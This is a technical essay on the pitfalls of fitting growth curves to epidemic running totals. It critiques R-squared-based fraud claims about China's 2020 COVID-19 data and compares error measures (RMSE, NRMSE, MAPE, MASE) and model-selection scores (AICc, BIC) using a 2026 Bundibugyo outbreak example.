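In early February 2020, a high R-squared on running totals became the basis for an accusation of fraud. A Reddit user fitted a quadratic to the COVID-19 totals China had reported up to 4 February, found an R-squared of 0.9995 for cases, and published a forecast that the next few reports nearly matched.

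In *Body Count*, the political scientist Hunt (2020) took this as evidence that the numbers were largely made up. Hunt argued that every epidemic grows exponentially until it is brought under control, so a quadratic "should be impossible". The financial magazine Barron's (2020) then reported that a similar formula accounted for 99.99 per cent of the variance in total deaths. Melody Goodman, a biostatistician at New York University, told the magazine, "I have never in my years seen an r-squared of 0.99." She considered 0.7 really good for public health data.

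A standard of 0.7 may suit data in which each observation is a different person, but it does not suit running totals. The article also concluded from the high score that there was almost no unexpected day-to-day variation, but R-squared on totals cannot show that. Hunt lists death totals that rise from 491 on 5 February to 908 on 10 February. A straight line fitted to those six totals has an R-squared of 0.997, even though daily deaths rose from 73 to 96 over the same days.

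The fit is also less close than an R-squared of 0.9995 suggests. R-squared uses squared distances, so the squared residuals added up to 0.0005 of the squared distances from the mean. The square root of 0.0005 is about 1/45, so the typical residual was about 1/45 of the typical distance from the mean. That distance was very large because the totals changed so much over those two weeks.

If the running total grows quadratically, new cases grow linearly. A straight line fitted to new cases over the same period had an R-squared of about 0.96, which is still high but less striking than the fit to the running total. A power law, which also has two adjustable parameters, fitted about equally well, with an R-squared of 0.966, so the data gave no clear reason to prefer the quadratic.

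The pattern also failed soon after people noticed it. Instead of rising steadily, new cases on Hunt's own list went from 3,697 on 6 February to 3,151, 3,387, 2,653 and 2,920. The curve also fails when extended backwards, because it implies negative numbers of new cases before about 20 January. Hunt said the levelling-off was to be expected from politically adjusted figures, since the government has to show progress at some point. But new cases would also level off in a real outbreak slowing under strict control measures. If both a match and a mismatch count as signs of fabrication, we can't use the curve to test whether the figures were fabricated.

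Hunt wrote in a postscript that cumulative data can look smoother than the process behind them, so he gave the high R-squared very little weight. He offered a test on daily deaths instead. If officials had set new deaths at 15 per cent of the previous total, then 14 per cent, then 13 and so on, the five days from 6 February would have had 74, 79, 83, 87 and 89 deaths. China reported 73, 73, 86, 89 and 96.

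This avoids the accumulated errors, but Hunt chose the starting percentage and the daily step after the five counts were known. Almost any smoothly rising rule can match five rising numbers. A straight line fitted to the same counts comes closer than Hunt's rule, giving 71, 77, 83, 90 and 96, and it doesn't assume that an official set targets.

### Why an epidemic can grow quadratically

Hunt's claim that uncontrolled epidemics must grow exponentially is too strong, because infected people can run out of susceptible contacts when infections cluster. *Piecewise quadratic growth during the 2019 novel coronavirus epidemic*, whose author is the astrophysicist Axel Brandenburg, gives a simple way for clustering to produce a quadratic:

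1. Picture the infected people as filling a disc. No new infections are possible inside it, because everyone there has already caught the disease or is isolated, so the disease spreads only at the edge.
2. If the disc contains N people, its area is proportional to N and its circumference to √N. The number of people at the edge is about 3.5√N.
3. If each person at the edge infects one new person in a time T, then dN/dt = 3.5√N/T.
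4. The solution that starts from zero is N = (3.5t/2T)², a quadratic.

The radius of the disc grows at a steady speed, and its area grows with the square of the radius. The edge could also be the boundary of a social network, where infected households pass the disease to the few outsiders they still meet.

Brandenburg's paper fits a curve to the running total of deaths, on the grounds that case counts depend more on how much testing a country does. Between late January and late February 2020, the total stayed close to (t/0.7)², with t in days from 20 January and a typical relative error of about 4 per cent. Exponential curves fitted to shorter stretches of the same period had errors of 6 to 8 per cent. Because these errors are measured relative to the curve, the growth of the total did not make the fit look better, but successive totals still shared their errors.

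The disc model shows that quadratic growth is possible without fraud, but it is weaker as a description of what happened in China. For a circular region, the fit implies that each infected person infects someone new every T = 1.2 days on average. From late March, when most deaths were outside China, it implies T = 0.16 days, or about four hours, which is unrealistically short. The paper therefore adds many separate hotspots, each with its own edge. That is plausible for a worldwide epidemic, but a model with an adjustable number of hotspots can fit many different curves.

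Other countries' data make China's close fit look less suspicious. Quillette's *The China Syndrome Part IV* (2020) applied the same method to South Korea, which few people accused of inventing its data, and found much the same pattern. A quadratic fitted the early case totals well but later went far too high. Blanco and colleagues fitted quadratics to the early totals of 28 countries and found an average R-squared of 0.992, and the quadratic beat the other simple curves in 25 of them. They chose each country's fitting period by finding where the curve changed shape, which helps raise R-squared. Their average shows that values above 0.99, which Goodman had never seen, were ordinary for totals like these. It does not show that a fit as close as China's was common, because an R-squared of 0.992 leaves sixteen times as much relative squared error as 0.9995.

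None of this proves that China's figures were accurate. R-squared cannot detect the most obvious kind of false reporting. If a government publishes exactly half of its cases every day, every residual and every distance from the mean halves, and R-squared stays the same. Real undercounts may be less regular, but they can be large. In April 2020, after a review, Wuhan added deaths to its toll that no curve fitted in February could have revealed. AP's *China's virus death toll revised up sharply after review* (2020) reported that the city's toll rose by 50 per cent to 3,869 and the national total from 3,342 to 4,632.

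The smoothness of China's running total is very weak evidence of whether the counts were honest, and better reasons for doubt came from outside the curve. Sherman (2020), in *5 reasons coronavirus statistics seem inconsistent*, noted that nobody was counting cases in China independently of the government, but also that overloaded hospitals and a shortage of tests could explain many oddities. Good Authority's *China is reporting big successes in the coronavirus fight* described officials' incentives to distort the numbers their superiors judge them by, and cases in which falsified local statistics had been admitted.

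### What happened when researchers knew the true answer

In *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015) measured how fitting running totals affects an estimate and its margin of error. They simulated 39-week outbreaks in which chance affected both who caught the disease and how many cases were reported. They created 500 data sets at each of three levels of reporting noise. They then fitted a deterministic transmission model to each data set twice, once using the weekly new cases and once using the running totals.

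Both methods estimated the basic reproduction number, R₀, the average number of people one infected person infects when everyone else is susceptible. Individual estimates were considerably off, but on average both methods came close to the true value. The simulated data came from the early phase of an outbreak, when new cases and running totals grow exponentially at the same rate, and that rate largely determines R₀. The methods may agree less well once growth slows and the two series have different shapes.

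Fits to new cases recovered the true amount of reporting noise, while fits to totals badly underestimated it, because totals are smooth and can be explained with little noise. As a result, fits to totals gave intervals for R₀ that were much too narrow. Their 99 per cent intervals contained the true value only about 25 per cent of the time.

This is the same pattern as in the straight-line example above, now in a full transmission model. Allowing for unequal variances does not fix the problem. King and colleagues used the negative binomial distribution rather than ordinary least squares, which allows counts to scatter more than the Poisson does and lets the variance grow with the count. But their method still treats successive totals as independent, and the intervals still failed.

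They then turned to the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014. For Sierra Leone, a deterministic model fitted to running totals gave a much narrower range of forecasts than a stochastic model fitted to weekly cases. Because both the type of model and the data changed, the comparison does not show how much of the false precision came from the totals alone. They still advise fitting new cases whenever possible and never fitting totals.

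### When running totals still have a use

One practical reason analysts fit running totals is that reports often come at irregular intervals. In mid-2014 the World Health Organization updated its Ebola counts every two to nine days, so the increase from one report to the next could be large just because more days had passed. A total avoids this problem because it can be plotted at whatever date it was published.

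Subtracting successive totals also avoids the problem of irregular reports, as long as the analyst accounts for the length of each interval. In *Temporal Variations in the Effective Reproduction Number*, Towers, Patterson-Lomba and Castillo-Chavez (2014) calculated the new cases between successive reports and compared them with the number an exponential curve predicted for that interval. The same method works for any growth curve, so irregular reports are a poor reason to fit totals. Towers and colleagues also warn that fitting totals can bias the estimates, because it gives too much weight to the late points, which are almost perfectly correlated.

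The best-known success in fitting running totals also comes from 2014. Chowell, Simonsen and colleagues (2014), in *Is West Africa Approaching a Catastrophic Phase*, fitted a logistic curve by least squares to 26 running totals of suspected, probable and confirmed Ebola cases in Liberia, starting on 18 June. The curve levelled off at about 5,000 cases, with a 95 per cent interval from 4,574 to 5,445, and came close to the next 14 reports. A transmission model published at about the same time projected that 27 per cent of the population of Monrovia, the capital, would be infected if nothing more was done. By mid-October the epidemic was already below that model's projected path, while the logistic curve had captured the slowdown.

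Its estimate of the final size was less accurate. Liberia's official count of suspected, probable and confirmed cases eventually passed 10,000, twice the estimate and far outside the interval. Some of the later increase may reflect better counting, but an interval of about 450 cases on either side was plainly too narrow, as expected from the covariance argument. For Sierra Leone and Guinea, the estimated final size kept rising as more reports came in.

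It is also doubtful that the success depended on using totals. The logistic curve had only two parameters and could show growth slowing, while the competing transmission model had six parameters fitted to ten observations and was based on the assumption that growth was still exponential. An analyst could have fitted the same logistic curve to new cases, where a slowdown is directly visible. Chowell and colleagues write that totals were required to smooth out random noise and uncertainty in reporting. Adding up the counts makes the graph smoother, but it carries the noise into every later total instead of removing it.

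Running totals are better for one kind of error, delayed reporting. If a laboratory reports 20 of Monday's cases on Tuesday, Monday's count of new cases is 20 too low and Tuesday's is 20 too high, but only Monday's running total is wrong. If all errors were of this kind, and each day's backlog were independent with variance s², the errors in the totals would also be independent. The error in each daily count would have a variance of 2s², and errors in neighbouring counts would have a correlation of −0.5.

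Real counts contain both kinds of error, so subtracting one total from the next does not guarantee independent errors. Longer intervals help because a backlog affects only the two ends of an interval, while the ordinary variation in new infections builds up throughout it. Backlogs therefore matter less in weekly counts than in daily ones, which is a good argument for fitting weekly new cases, as King and colleagues did. Weekly counts also keep most of the smoothing that makes totals attractive.

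Corrections to the running total are harder to deal with. On 30 May 2026 the Congolese authorities removed 25 confirmed Bundibugyo cases from it. This lowers the average between reports 15 and 20 from 28.6 new cases a day to the 23.6 in the table, and the table does not show on which earlier days the removed cases had been counted. Adding the 25 cases back changes the Gompertz curve's R-squared on new cases only from 0.67 to 0.65. But Mwenebitu and colleagues had no log of revisions, so they could not tell how large the other corrections were or whether they raised or lowered the total.

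## Root mean square error and the ways of normalising it

R-squared has no units, so a reader can't learn from it whether a curve typically misses by 4 cases or by 400. The root mean square error (RMSE) answers that question, because it is measured in cases:

RMSE = √(SSE/n)

where n is the number of observations. For the Gompertz curve on the 13 tabulated Bundibugyo totals, the squared residuals add up to about 19,700. Dividing by 13 gives 1,515, and the square root of that is 38.9 cases.

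The mean absolute error (MAE), which averages the sizes of the residuals without squaring them, is a little smaller than the RMSE, at 33.0 cases. The RMSE is never below the MAE, and the gap widens when a few errors are much larger than the rest. For example, four errors of 10 cases give an MAE and an RMSE of 10, while three errors of zero and one of 40 give an MAE of 10 and an RMSE of 20.

Mwenebitu and colleagues report an RMSE of 34.14 for the Gompertz curve, 55.94 for the logistic and 127.97 for the exponential, using all 21 of their reports. Their Gompertz figure is lower than the 38.9 for 13 reports because it includes the eight in the appendix, which the curve fits more closely, with an RMSE of about 25. Some programs divide the sum of squared errors by n − p instead of n, where p is the number of parameters, which would raise 38.9 to 44.4.

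### One curve, many normalised errors

An RMSE of 39 cases is small for an outbreak of 2,000 people, but it would make a fitted curve useless for an outbreak of 50. To compare outbreaks of different sizes, analysts divide the RMSE by a measure of the data's size or spread, which gives the normalised RMSE (NRMSE). There is no standard divisor, so the table applies the common ones to the Gompertz curve, both for the 13 totals and for the 12 averages of new cases per day between them. The RMSE for the daily averages is 7.3 cases a day.

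| Divisor | Running totals: divisor | NRMSE | New cases per day: divisor | NRMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 839 | 4.6% | 33.8 | 22% |
| Range (largest minus smallest) | 2,065 | 1.9% | 42.1 | 17% |
| Standard deviation | 658 | 5.9% | 12.7 | 57% |
| Largest value | 2,073 | 1.9% | 52.8 | 14% |
| Last value | 2,073 | 1.9% | 46.8 | 16% |
| Fitted final size K | 3,512 | 1.1% | – | – |

On the running totals alone, the highest NRMSE is more than five times the lowest, although the curve and the data are the same. If one paper reports an NRMSE of 2 per cent and another reports 5 per cent, the second curve may well be the better one. Readers can't compare them unless both papers name the divisor and the series. Under a rule that accepts any NRMSE below 10 per cent, this curve would pass on running totals and fail on new cases, whichever divisor the analyst used.

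### The same information as R-squared

With the standard deviation as the divisor, NRMSE is R-squared in another form. The variance of the observed counts is SST/n, so

NRMSE² = (SSE/n)/(SST/n) = SSE/SST = 1 − R²

For the Gompertz curve, the square of the normalised error is 0.0591² = 0.0035, which equals 1 − R² = 1 − 0.9965. This identity holds only if both scores use the same data and the error is divided by the population standard deviation, which is calculated with n. Many programs use n − 1 by default, which changes the normalised error from 5.9 per cent to 5.7 per cent.

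The other divisors taken from the data don't add evidence either. The standard deviation of the 13 totals is 0.785 times their mean, so anyone who knows that ratio can convert an R-squared of 0.9965 into the 4.6 per cent in the table. A paper that reports a high R-squared and a low NRMSE for the same fit has reported one result twice. NRMSE does make it easier to tell fits apart when R-squared is close to 1. R-squared values of 0.991 and 0.9965 look almost equal, but the corresponding errors are 9.4 and 5.9 per cent of the standard deviation.

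In *A computational tool for trend analysis and forecast of the COVID-19 pandemic*, Paiva, Afonso and colleagues (2020) fitted Richards curves to running totals for countries, US counties and Brazilian states and cities, adding a second curve where a second wave had begun. For each fit, their program prints the RMSE divided by the fitted final size and the squared correlation between the observed and fitted totals.

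For Canada, with data from 12 March to 12 August 2020, the normalised error was 0.49 per cent for cases and 0.55 per cent for deaths. Multiplying these by the fitted final sizes, 122,407 cases and 9,030 deaths, gives RMSEs of about 600 cases and 50 deaths. The squared correlation, which should be close to R-squared here, was 0.9998 for both. An R-squared of 0.9998 would mean an RMSE of √0.0002 times the standard deviation, or 1.4 per cent of it. The reported 0.49 per cent is lower mainly because it is a percentage of the fitted final size, which is about three times the standard deviation.

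Dividing the RMSE by the final size favours curves that predict larger outbreaks, even when the residuals are identical, because the final size is itself a prediction of the fitted curve. The other divisors in the table don't have this drawback. On the 13 Bundibugyo totals, the logistic curve's RMSE is 1.6 times the Gompertz curve's. After each is divided by its own predicted final size, K, the ratio rises to 2.3, solely because the Gompertz curve predicts a larger outbreak.

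Neither score indicated that the Canadian forecast would be wrong. The program estimated that 98 per cent of all cases would have occurred by 11 August, one day before the data ended, but Canada had more than half a million confirmed cases by the end of 2020. The data ended before the later wave, so no measure of fit could have revealed it.

Paiva and colleagues also included a more informative check. Their program refits the curve with the data available on each earlier day and calculates an index of how much the predicted final size changes, where 1 means no change. Over three weeks, the index for deaths was 0.963 in the city of São Paulo and 0.873 in São Paulo state, where the predicted total had risen from about 37,000 to 44,000 in four weeks. Such instability is a good reason to doubt a prediction, and a single RMSE would not show it, although a stable prediction can still be wrong.

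### What the divisor hides

As in a least-squares fit, the largest counts have most of the influence on RMSE. A 5 per cent miss is about 5 cases at report 10, when the total was 105, and about 104 cases at report 61. The later miss adds nearly 400 times as much to the squared error. The program by Paiva and colleagues gives later counts even more weight, because it multiplies each squared residual by the day number when it fits the curve.

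Dividing the error in a running total by the total's range or last value makes the score improve as the outbreak continues. The steady outbreak from the previous section has 35 expected cases a day and a daily scatter of 10. After i days the expected total is 35i, while the accumulated error is typically 10√i. Between day 15 and day 60 this error doubles from about 39 cases to 77, but it falls from about 7.4 per cent of the total to 3.7 per cent, even though the daily counts are no more predictable. A long outbreak therefore tends to have a lower NRMSE than a short one even if the curve describes both equally well.

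When normalising a forecast's error, it matters whether the divisor was known when the forecast was made. According to *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026) from ESCMID, a European society of infectious-disease specialists, the Democratic Republic of the Congo had recorded 5,514 confirmed cases by 22 August. Suppose a forecast made on 14 July had missed that total by 1,000 cases. The error would be 18 per cent of the eventual total, but 48 per cent of the 2,073 cases known on the day of the forecast. If the outbreak had reached only 3,000 cases by 22 August, the same miss would be 33 per cent of the eventual total. Dividing by the eventual total therefore makes the same miss look smaller when an outbreak turns out larger, which is often when mistakes matter most. A divisor fixed on the day of the forecast avoids this.

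### Percentage errors and small counts

The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) scales each miss by its own observation:

MAPE = (100/n) Σ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ|/yᵢ

The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each error by the observed count, which stops the late counts from dominating but lets the smallest ones dominate instead. At the first Bundibugyo report, the Gompertz curve gives 51 cases and the country reported 8, an error of 540 per cent. The MAPE is 53 per cent over all 13 totals and 13 per cent without the first report.

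MAPE also favours low predictions. A prediction can't be more than 100 per cent too low unless it is negative, but it can be too high by any percentage. Predicting zero cases at every report gives a MAPE of exactly 100 per cent, which is better than the scores of the logistic curve (108 per cent), the straight line (201 per cent) and the exponential (257 per cent). But the zero prediction has an RMSE of 1,066 cases, far higher than that of any of the three.

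MAPE divides by the observed count, so it is undefined when that count is zero, as is common for new cases in small areas. Panja, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EpiCastBench*, collected 40 epidemic datasets to compare 15 forecasting methods. In their daily COVID-19 data for China's provinces, 75 per cent of the counts were zero.

One remedy is to add up the errors and the counts before dividing. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) uses this weighted version:

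WMAPE = Σ|yᵢ − ŷᵢ| / Σ|yᵢ|

The WMAPE is 429/10,906, or 3.9 per cent, for the Gompertz curve, 6.2 per cent for the logistic and still 100 per cent for predicting zero, so the absurd ranking disappears. But WMAPE is the MAE divided by the mean count, so large counts dominate again, though less than they do with squared errors.

Panja and colleagues used the symmetric version, SMAPE, which has several definitions. A common one divides each miss by the average of the observed and predicted values:

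SMAPE = (100/n) Σ 2|yᵢ − ŷᵢ|/(|yᵢ| + |ŷᵢ|)

When the observed count is zero, the symmetric mean absolute percentage error (SMAPE) is 200 per cent for any positive prediction, so forecasts of 1 case and 1,000 cases get the same score. Panja and colleagues left out SMAPE for one set of Malaysian dengue data because the many zeros made it unstable.

### Errors on the logarithmic scale

Taking logarithms before calculating the RMSE turns it into a measure of ratios:

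log RMSE = √[(1/n) Σ (ln yᵢ − ln ŷᵢ)²]

If the observed count is 100, predictions of 50 and 200 are wrong by 50 and 100 per cent, but both have a log error of 0.69 because both are off by a factor of two. The Gompertz curve's log RMSE is 0.55, so its predictions are typically off by a factor of about 1.7 (e^0.55). Excluding the first report lowers the log RMSE to 0.20, a factor of about 1.2.

Log errors are especially useful when growth is roughly exponential. If a forecast gets the daily growth rate wrong by 0.01, its log error after 30 days is 30 × 0.01 = 0.3, whether the outbreak started that month with 50 cases or 5,000. The same mistake would make the error in cases a hundred times larger in the second outbreak. But a hospital has to plan beds for a number of patients, so an error of 1,000 cases is worse for it than an error of 10.

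Zero has no logarithm, so analysts often add 1 to every count before taking logs, which substantially changes small counts but barely affects large ones. Negative numbers have no logarithm either, so the straight line through the Bundibugyo totals has no log error at the first two reports, where it is below zero.

### Errors relative to a naive baseline

A further option is to divide by the error of a forecast that needs no model. Theil's U, named after the economist Henri Theil, exists in several versions. A simple one is

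U = RMSE of the forecast / RMSE of the naive forecast

with both calculated on the same dates. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which Hyndman and Koehler proposed in 2006 in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, takes its divisor from the earlier data instead:

MASE = MAE of the forecast / average of |yᵢ − yᵢ₋₁| in the data used for fitting

The divisor is the average error, over past data, of a forecast that repeats the previous value. On either measure, a value below 1 means a smaller error than the benchmark.

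Suppose a district reports 20, 26, 22, 30 and 28 new cases in five successive weeks. A model, updated weekly, predicts 33 and 35 for the next two weeks, and the district reports 30 and 40.

1. The model's errors are 3 and 5, so its MAE is 4 and its RMSE is 4.1.
2. The earlier weekly changes were 6, 4, 8 and 2, which average 5. MASE is 4/5, or 0.8.
3. Repeating the previous week's count would have given 28 and 30, with errors of 2 and 10 and an RMSE of 7.2. U is 4.1/7.2, or 0.57.

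U is lower mainly because the naive forecast had a large error at the jump from 30 to 40. That jump affects MASE only through the model's own error, since the MASE divisor was fixed in advance. However, the divisor measures changes over one week, so if the model had forecast eight weeks ahead, its MASE could be well above 1 even if it beat a naive forecast over the same eight weeks.

MASE is also undefined if the count never changed during the fitting period, because its divisor is then zero. Panja and colleagues omitted MASE for the longer COVID-19 forecasts in Chile and Canada, where they found that long runs of zeros in the test period made the scores unstable.

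The baseline also has to suit the data. For a running total, a "same as last time" forecast predicts no new cases, which makes it a very weak baseline during an outbreak. The average change between the 13 Bundibugyo totals is 172 cases, so even the straight line, with an MAE of 78, scores 0.46 against this baseline. A naive forecast that continues the recent daily increase is a fairer baseline for totals.

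### The measure determines the best forecast

These measures don't just weigh the same mistakes differently. When the future is uncertain, they also reward different forecasts. Suppose next week's new cases are equally likely to be 20, 30, 40, 60 or 200. The best single forecast depends on the score:

| Score to minimise | Best forecast | What that number is |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error (RMSE) | 70 | mean |
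| Squared log error | 49 | geometric mean |
| Absolute error (MAE) | 40 | median |
| Absolute percentage error (MAPE) | 30 | a median that gives small outcomes more weight |

For squared error, the reason is algebraic. If Y is the future count and f the forecast, the expected squared error is

E(Y − f)² = Var(Y) + (E(Y) − f)²

The forecaster can't change the variance, so the best forecast is the mean, which makes the second term zero. For absolute error, raising the forecast by one case reduces the error by one for every outcome above the forecast and increases it by one for every outcome below. This lowers the expected error as long as more than half of the probability lies above the forecast, so the best forecast is the median.

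In this example, a forecast of 70 has an RMSE of 66 and an MAE of 52, while a forecast of 40 has an RMSE of 73 and an MAE of 42. The two forecasters hold the same correct beliefs about the outbreak but summarise them differently, so RMSE favours the forecast of 70 and MAE favours the forecast of 40. This difference is likely to matter for epidemics because a small chance of a very large outbreak often pulls the mean above the median. Researchers should therefore state which summary of the forecast they scored. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* does this, and it correctly pairs absolute error with the forecast median.

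Published rankings can depend on the measure too. In *Comparative study of Bayesian and Frequentist methods for epidemic forecasting*, Karami, Luo and colleagues (2025) fitted the same transmission models by least squares and by Bayesian inference, which starts with a probability distribution for each parameter and updates it using the data. They tested both methods on simulated outbreaks and on data from the 1918 influenza pandemic, the Bombay plague of 1896–97 and COVID-19.

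Karami and colleagues found that least squares often had lower MAE and RMSE than the Bayesian fits, but the Bayesian fits generally gave a more reliable account of the uncertainty. Before the peak, the Bayesian fits also tended to predict better, especially those with uniform priors. The study compared only one version of each method, so it doesn't settle which approach is better in general. The ranking of the methods depended more on whether they were judged by point error or uncertainty than on whether point error was measured by MAE or RMSE, so adding a second measure of point error would probably not have revealed the main disagreement.

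## Choosing between curves that fit equally well

R-squared and RMSE don't account for the number of parameters in a curve. This matters because a curve with more parameters can't have a worse least-squares fit than a simpler curve it contains, meaning one obtained by fixing a parameter. For example, the Richards curve with s = 1 is the logistic, so the best Richards fit over all values of s has a squared error no higher than that of the best logistic.

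In *Comparative analysis of phenomenological growth models applied to epidemic outbreaks*, Bürger, Chowell and Lara-Diaz (2019) fitted four curves to new cases from 37 outbreaks, most of them Ebola, and compared their RMSE with no penalty for extra parameters. The curves were the logistic, the Gompertz, and a generalised version of each that replaces C with C^p in the growth equation. The generalised logistic, C′ = rC^p(1 − C/K), is the ordinary logistic when p = 1. It had the lowest RMSE in 30 of the 37 outbreaks.

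The generalised logistic was certain to fit at least as well as the logistic, which is the same curve with p fixed at 1. The two had equal error in the four outbreaks where the best value of p was 1. The generalised logistic also had lower error than the generalised Gompertz in 30 outbreaks, which is better evidence for it because those two curves have the same number of parameters.

The rule also helps check the computing. If a larger curve fits worse than one it contains, either the search stopped too early or the analyst's limits on the parameters ruled out the simpler curve. The Richards curve becomes the Gompertz as s approaches zero, but in the Bundibugyo fits the Richards has an RMSE of 34.40 and the Gompertz 34.14. Mwenebitu and colleagues had required s to be at least 0.01, and the search ended at that limit, just short of the Gompertz. Liyanage and colleagues fitted a generalised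 Richards curve to weekly mpox counts and got a mean squared error of about 22,000, compared with 7,700 for the ordinary Richards curve, which the generalised curve contains. An incomplete search is the more likely explanation for that result.

### AICc and BIC

AICc and BIC add a penalty for each parameter. Both start from the likelihood L, which measures how probable the observed counts are under the fitted curve and an assumed distribution of errors. For independent, normally distributed errors with equal variance,

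−2 ln L = n ln(SSE/n) + n[1 + ln(2π)]

The two scores are then

AICc = −2 ln L + 2k + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

BIC = −2 ln L + k ln(n)

where n is the number of observations and k the number of estimated parameters. Lower scores are better. Mwenebitu and colleagues count the variance of the residuals as a parameter, so k is 4 for the Gompertz curve. With their 21 observations, its AICc works out as follows:

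1. SSE/n is the square of the RMSE, 34.14² = 1,165.5, and its logarithm is 7.061. Multiplying by 21 gives 148.3.
2. The constant part is 21 × 2.838 = 59.6, so −2 ln L is 207.9.
3. The penalty is 2 × 4 + (2 × 4 × 5)/16 = 10.5.
4. AICc is 207.9 + 10.5 = 218.4.

The first four rows below match the published scores. The last row is calculated from the RMSE that Mwenebitu and colleagues report for a Richards curve without the limit on s.

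| Curve | k | RMSE | −2 ln L | AICc penalty | AICc | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 3 | 127.97 | 263.4 | 7.4 | 270.8 | 272.5 |
| Logistic | 4 | 55.94 | 228.6 | 10.5 | 239.1 | 240.8 |
| Gompertz | 4 | 34.14 | 207.9 | 10.5 | 218.4 | 220.1 |
| Richards, s at least 0.01 | 5 | 34.40 | 208.2 | 14.0 | 222.2 | 223.4 |
| Richards, s unrestricted | 5 | 18.9 | 183.0 | 14.0 | 197.0 | 198.3 |

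The restricted Richards curve scores 3.8 points worse than the Gompertz on AICc, and 3.5 of those points are the penalty for its extra parameter. With 21 observations, the parameter would have to cut the squared error by about 15 per cent to offset this penalty. The Gompertz and the logistic have the same penalty, so the 20.7-point gap between them comes entirely from squared error. The Gompertz's Akaike weight is about 32,000 times the logistic's.

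Mwenebitu and colleagues rank the Gompertz curve first, but this ranking depends on the limit they set on s. Without that limit, the search converged at s ≈ −0.66, with a final size above 24,000 cases. The shape parameter then cuts the squared error by 69 per cent, and the AICc is about 197, which is 21 points better than the Gompertz score.

The limit on s is meant to exclude biologically implausible solutions, but a negative s isn't implausible in itself. At s = −1/3 the formula becomes the von Bertalanffy curve, a standard growth curve in biology. There may be good reasons to rule out a final size of 24,000, but they have to come from knowledge of the disease and the response to it, because the excluded curve fits the data better.

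### Where the scores can mislead

AICc and BIC rank only the curves an analyst offers. A quadratic fitted by least squares to the 13 tabulated Bundibugyo totals, −50.7 + 17.98t + 0.2784t², leaves a squared error of about 9,400, less than half of the 19,700 that the Gompertz leaves on the same points. Both curves have three parameters, so the quadratic's AICc would be nearly 10 points lower. (Refitting the Gompertz to these 13 points would lower its error only slightly.)

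The quadratic is obviously flawed, as it gives −32 cases at the first report and never levels off. But it would have ranked above every curve on the published list except perhaps the unrestricted Richards. Extending it to 14 January 2027 gives about 21,000 cases, compared with 3,508 for the Gompertz. Ranking first on that list therefore does not mean the data support a curve that is levelling off.

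The curves must also be fitted to identical data. Only the differences between AICc scores are meaningful. Counting the Bundibugyo cases in hundreds, for example, would lower every score in the table by 193 but leave the differences unchanged. Scores for running totals, new cases and logarithms of counts can't be compared, and neither can scores based on different numbers of observations.

Liyanage and colleagues seem to have compared AICs calculated from different numbers of counts, 90 for the generalised Richards curve and 100 for the other four. They judged the generalised Richards curve the best for their COVID-19 data because its AIC was 1,646, more than 100 points below the next curve, although its mean squared error was more than twice that of three of the others. They reported that 96.67 per cent of counts fell inside its 95 per cent interval, which is possible with 90 counts (87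 of them) but not with 100. Their formula also gives roughly the reported AIC when n is 90. With the same mean squared error on 100 counts, the AIC would have been about 1,840, well above the AICs of those three curves.

The factor of 32,000 also assumes independent errors, but successive running totals share most of their errors. If, as a rough illustration, the 21 totals carried only as much information as seven independent observations, the gap between the Gompertz and the logistic would shrink from 20.7 points to 6.9, and the factor from 32,000 to about 30. The small-sample penalty would also grow enough for the Gompertz to beat the unrestricted Richards curve. The preference for the Gompertz over the logistic is therefore fairly robust, but the choice between a final size of 3,500 and one of 24,000 depends on treating the errors as independent, which they are not.

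### Identifiability

A parameter is identifiable if values very different from the best-fitting one fit the data clearly worse. It is structurally unidentifiable if several values would remain possible even with data free of gaps and noise. It is practically unidentifiable if such data would determine its value but the available counts are too few or too noisy to do so.

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) notes that three exact values of a logistic curve are enough to determine its three parameters, so estimating them poses no structural problem. It adds that there is no reason to suppose the underlying process is logistic. For instance, a more complicated network of contacts can make growth slow in a different way.

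With real counts from early in an outbreak, K is practically unidentifiable. Rearranging the logistic formula gives

C(t) = a exp(rt) [1 − C(t)/K], where a = K exp(−rt₀)

The logistic is therefore an exponential curve reduced by the fraction C/K. While C is far below K, this fraction is close to zero, so the data determine only r and a. Doubling K and moving the inflection later by ln(2)/r days leaves r and a unchanged. If the exponential gives 105 cases on some day, a logistic with a final size of 2,000 gives about 100 and one with a final size of 20,000 gives about 104. Chance typically shifts a count of that size by 10, which is enough to hide the difference.

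A similar problem affects the unrestricted Richards curve, even though the Bundibugyo outbreak had already passed 2,000 cases. With a negative s, the formula can be written as

C(t) = K {1 − exp[−r(t − t₁)]}^(1/m)

where m = −s and t₁ is the time at which the curve leaves zero. For small x, 1 − exp(−x) is close to x, so while r(t − t₁) is small,

C(t) ≈ K r^(1/m) (t − t₁)^(1/m)

With m = 0.66, the running total grows roughly as time to the power 1.5, and K and r appear only in the product K r^1.5. The counts determine this product much better than they determine K. For example, one curve with K = 24,000 starts just before the first report and passes through the last count. Doubling K to 48,000 and lowering r so that the curve still passes through that count changes it by at most about 25 cases in between.

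On this curve, with s = −0.66, the inflection comes at about 20 per cent of the final size, or 4,700 cases, so new cases would still have been rising on 14 July. On the Gompertz curve, they peak around report 43. Mwenebitu and colleagues conclude that the data up to report 61 are not enough to identify the final size and that readers should not treat the fitted K as an estimate of it. The unrestricted fit does suggest that 3,512 was too low, but it sets no useful upper limit.

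A profile likelihood reveals identifiability problems that a table of best-fitting parameters can't show. To draw one for K, the analyst fixes K at each of many values, refits the other parameters and records the likelihood. According to *Implementing measurement error models with mechanistic mathematical models in a likelihood-based framework* (2023), a narrow peak means that the parameter is practically identifiable, and a wide, flat profile means that it is not.

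Liyanage and colleagues were more optimistic. They showed algebraically that the Gompertz, Richards and several related curves are structurally identifiable from new cases. Every curve also passed their test of practical identifiability, in which they generated 1,000 noisy data sets from the fitted curve at each of four noise levels, refitted the curve to each data set, and measured how far the parameters moved.

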